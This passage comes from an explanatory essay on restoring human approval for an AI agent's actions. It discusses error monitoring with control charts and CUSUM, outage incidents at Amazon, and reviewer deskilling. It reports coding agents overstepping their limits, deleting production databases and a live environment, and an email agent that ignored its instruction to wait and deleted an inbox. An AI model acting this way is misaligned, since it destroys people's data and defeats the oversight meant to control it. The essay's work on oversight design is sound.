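| Loss of logging | The record of the agent's actions stops | Automatic, for every class |

Most of these events can restore approval automatically, because a program can detect them or act as soon as someone reports them. A near miss is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the cap works, or it may be the first sign of a new fault. If every reported near miss restored approval, staff who dislike reviewing would also have a reason to stop reporting near misses. The bank could have a manager look at each one within a day, and approval could return automatically after two of the same kind in a month.

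A new model or permission is the easiest trigger to plan for, because the bank usually knows about it in advance. Hsu and colleagues' profiles also lapse after such changes. Loss of logging is easy to overlook, because a day without records can look like a day without errors on a manager's screen. If the clerk needs the log to judge the agent's proposals, the agent should stop until the log works again.

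None of these triggers protects the bank from the first catastrophic action. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion of PocketOS's database took a single command and caused a 30-hour outage. Restoring approval afterwards would have prevented only a second deletion, so a bank shouldn't exempt such actions from approval just because it can bring the checkpoint back later.

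### Why returning needs less evidence than removing

Suppose the bank suspects that its agent has started to get 1 payment in 100 wrong. Reviewing 100 payments costs $100. A clerk who catches 60% of the errors will save an average of $2,400 over those payments if the suspicion is right, and almost nothing if it is wrong. Approval is therefore worth restoring if the suspicion has more than about a 4% chance of being right.

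The same threshold applies when the bank removes approval, so it should first be about 96% sure that the agent isn't that bad. Reaching that confidence takes hundreds of clean cases, but two or three strange payments can be enough to lose it, so restoring approval takes less evidence than removing it.

The threshold depends on how often the reviewer catches bad payments. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, reviewing 100 payments would save only $544, and the suspicion would need an 18% chance of being right to justify the review. A bank with reviewers like that should respond to trouble by lowering the agent's spending cap or stopping its payments.

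### How to detect a rising error rate

Case notes suit a statistical test better than payments do, because wrong notes are common enough to count. Suppose the agent writes 500 notes a day without approval, and a clerk checks a random 50 of them afterwards. The bank tolerates an error rate of 2%, or an average of one wrong note a day in the sample. At the costs given earlier, reviewing every note is worth the cost if the clerk would correct more than 5% of them. The bank therefore wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 6%, or an average of three wrong notes a day in the sample.

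The simplest method is a control chart, on which the bank plots the number of wrong notes each day and marks a limit. If the limit is five, an agent whose error rate stays at 2% will cause a false alarm about once in 312 working days. But the chart will take an average of 5.6 days to detect a rise to 6%, and 20 days to detect a rise to 4%. It is slow because it compares only one day's count with the limit at a time, so a week of slightly bad days doesn't trigger an alarm.

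A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds the bad days together. If x is the number of wrong notes the clerk finds on day t, the score S is:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t−1) + x(t) − 2

The bank keeps a score that goes up after a day with more than two errors and down after a day with fewer. Two is halfway between the one error a day that the bank expects and the three that would worry it. The score never falls below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later decline. When the score reaches a limit, here 4, the bank requires human approval again.

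| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes found | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In this invented example, the test signals on day 9, although no single day reached the control chart's limit of five. With a lower limit for the score, the test would detect trouble sooner but cause more false alarms. The next table shows the average number of working days before the test signals in each case, if the score starts at zero.

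| Limit | Between false alarms, at 2% | To detect 4% | To detect 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 167 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 620 | 14.4 | 4.4 |

At 6%, the agent writes 20 more wrong notes a day than at 2%. A limit of 2 instead of 4 would detect the rise about two days sooner and prevent 38 wrong notes, which would cost $760 to fix. But it would also cause about five more false alarms in a year of 250 working days. If each one brought back approval for four days, at $500 a day, they would cost about $10,000. A limit of 4 is clearly better for notes, but if each error cost $4,000, the bank should choose a limit of 2.

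A tiring clerk can hide a worsening agent from this test too, so the bank should plant some wrong notes in the daily sample.

For payments, the bank needs other signals. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 2,000 from the earlier example, a clerk who samples 100 payments a day finds an error about once every 20 days. Even if the rate quadrupled, the clerk would find only about one every five days. Customer complaints, returned transfers and payments stopped by the cap would reveal a problem sooner, because they can come from any payment, not just the sampled ones.

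### Avoiding constant switching

If the bank removed approval below an error rate of 4% and restored it above 4%, an agent close to that rate would switch back and forth every few days, and the clerks would not know what they were responsible for. A gap between the two limits prevents most of this switching. For example, the bank could remove approval only at 2% or less and restore it only when the test finds evidence of a much higher rate. Weber and Taneja also base demotion on a rate instead of on single errors to avoid this switching.

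The bank can also take a smaller step before bringing back approval. When the score reaches 2, the clerk could check 100 notes a day instead of 50. This would show sooner whether approval is needed again, and it wouldn't delay the agent's work. If the bank does bring approval back, it should keep it for a minimum number of cases, such as 200, and count only cases from after the repair.

Weber and Taneja distinguish alarms caused by a decline in the agent from those caused by a change in how the professional works or in the scoring criteria. They would roll back the agent and review it more often only in the first case. At the bank, a new clerk with stricter standards could set off the alarm even if the agent hadn't got worse. The bank can check for this by asking the clerk to regrade some of last month's notes, but it should keep approval in place in the meantime.

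Approval should usually return only for the class of action that went wrong. If wrong payments caused the alarm, also restoring approval for 500 notes a day would make the payments hard to spot among routine requests. California applied the same principle when it barred Waymo from freeways but left city streets open. Approval should return more widely when several classes share a fault. An agent that looks up the wrong customer will get its notes, emails and payments wrong, and an agent that gives false accounts of its work casts doubt on its record in every class.

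### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon brought back some human review after outages in 2025 and 2026, though it disputes what caused them and what review it required. Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which said the agent had the same permissions as its operator. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

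Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that tracks customers' cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

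The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged the incident but said it didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both accounts of the December interruption describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon doesn't deny that AI tools were involved, though it called their involvement a coincidence. The dispute is mainly about whether to blame the agent or the person who gave it those permissions. AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

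Amazon's shopping site then had several outages in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one no longer included the reference to AI.

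The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly announced the rule in an email, but that Amazon denies these engineers need such a sign-off.

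Amazon also disputes the cause of the retail outages. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Canadian Occupational Safety, relying on other outlets' accounts of internal documents, describes a broader measure. For 90 days, engineers who changed any of about 335 critical retail systems would need extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks. This is compatible with Amazon's denial because the requirements depend on which system an engineer changes, not on whether AI helped. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon planned a separate rule for AI-assisted changes and dropped it, or whether the reports misdescribed a narrower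 plan.

A checkpoint for critical systems is better than one for AI-assisted changes, which would cover a harmless edit to a help page and miss a dangerous change that an engineer typed by hand. The weakness of the reported reset is its fixed length, since 90 days without an outage may only mean that engineers made fewer changes. Amazon could instead have ended the extra approvals once it had evidence that its new safeguards worked.

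### Whether approval would have stopped the failures

A second engineer might well have stopped the December deletion. Few people would knowingly agree to delete a live service to repair it, and a rare request to a colleague is likely to get more attention than the fiftieth prompt of a session. But the second engineer would have needed to know that the environment was live. Narrower permissions would have stopped the agent even if nobody was paying attention, and they address the cause Amazon itself gives.

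Requiring approval for the agent's actions would not have stopped the change based on the outdated wiki, because an engineer made that change. A colleague reviewing it might have known that the page was old, or might have checked the change against the same page. Amazon says AI tools played no part in the remaining retail outages, so a checkpoint for agents is irrelevant to them.

A data loss in February 2026 shows how an attentive owner can still let a harmful action through. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what exists, but Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so the agent began to build everything again. He noticed the long list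 of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

Grigorev then copied the old state file across. The agent started using it without his noticing, and said that deleting the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. That seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a hidden copy and restored the data about 24 hours later.

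Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. An ordinary approval prompt might not have prevented the loss, since he had read the agent's proposal and found it reasonable. A list of what the command would delete, including the live database, probably would have prevented it.

His response was close to what a bank should do. He brought back full manual control for one class of actions, Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, but he still uses Claude Code for other work. He also turned on deletion protection, stored backups separately and set up a nightly test that restores one of them, because he had assumed his backups would survive.

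The inbox deletion that Yan describes happened the same month. The researcher was Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and her agent, OpenClaw, ignored the checkpoint. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the agent condensed the messages to fit its memory. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

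The agent had behaved well for weeks, but only on a small inbox, so work on a large one should have counted as unfamiliar. The checkpoint also existed only as a sentence in the conversation. If the email program had refused to delete anything without her confirmation, the agent could have lost that sentence without doing harm.

### Whether people can still do the job

A restored checkpoint works only if the reviewers can still judge what they approve. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into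 cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop could be small. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The decline could also reflect lost effort rather than lost skill, since doctors who are used to a program that marks growths may search less carefully without it. Either would worry a bank that wants its clerks to take over again. The doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so occasional unaided work may not be enough to prevent a decline.

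Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at controlling the aircraft by hand and reading the instruments, but could mostly still do both. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew seemed to retain these skills better.

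If clerks are similar, they will remember how to correct an account number long after they have lost the habit of asking whether the payment makes sense. Engineers may face the same problem. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent has read-only access to the cloud accounts, and an engineer decides what to do. After one alarm at 2:33 a.m., the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer only had to read it and choose the next step. But engineers who always start from a finished diagnosis get little practice at diagnosing problems themselves.

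The most direct remedy is for people to practice the whole task regularly. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A bank's clerks could repair five failed payments a day from the customer's instructions, without seeing the agent's answers, and then compare their repairs with the agent's. The clerks would learn what they had missed, and the bank would get fresh evidence about the agent. Engineers could likewise write their own diagnoses of some alarms before reading the agent's.

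Practice can't make up for missing staff. If an agent sends 1,000 payments a day and a clerk can review 80 carefully, a bank needs 13 clerks to review every payment. If it has kept only two, it can restore the checkpoint only by limiting the agent to 160 payments a day, and it should work out beforehand which payments can wait. Senior reviewers are harder to replace at short notice. Roytburg points out that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before its outages, though the published accounts don't show that the cuts caused them.

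Drills can show whether the plan works. A few times a year, the bank could switch approval back on without warning for an afternoon and plant some wrong payments. It should measure how long the clerks take to start reviewing competently, what share of the planted errors they catch and how long the queue grows. A drill also tests the switch, including whether the manager on duty can use a phone to stop the agent. If the clerks miss most of the planted errors, the bank has no working checkpoint to bring back until they have retrained.
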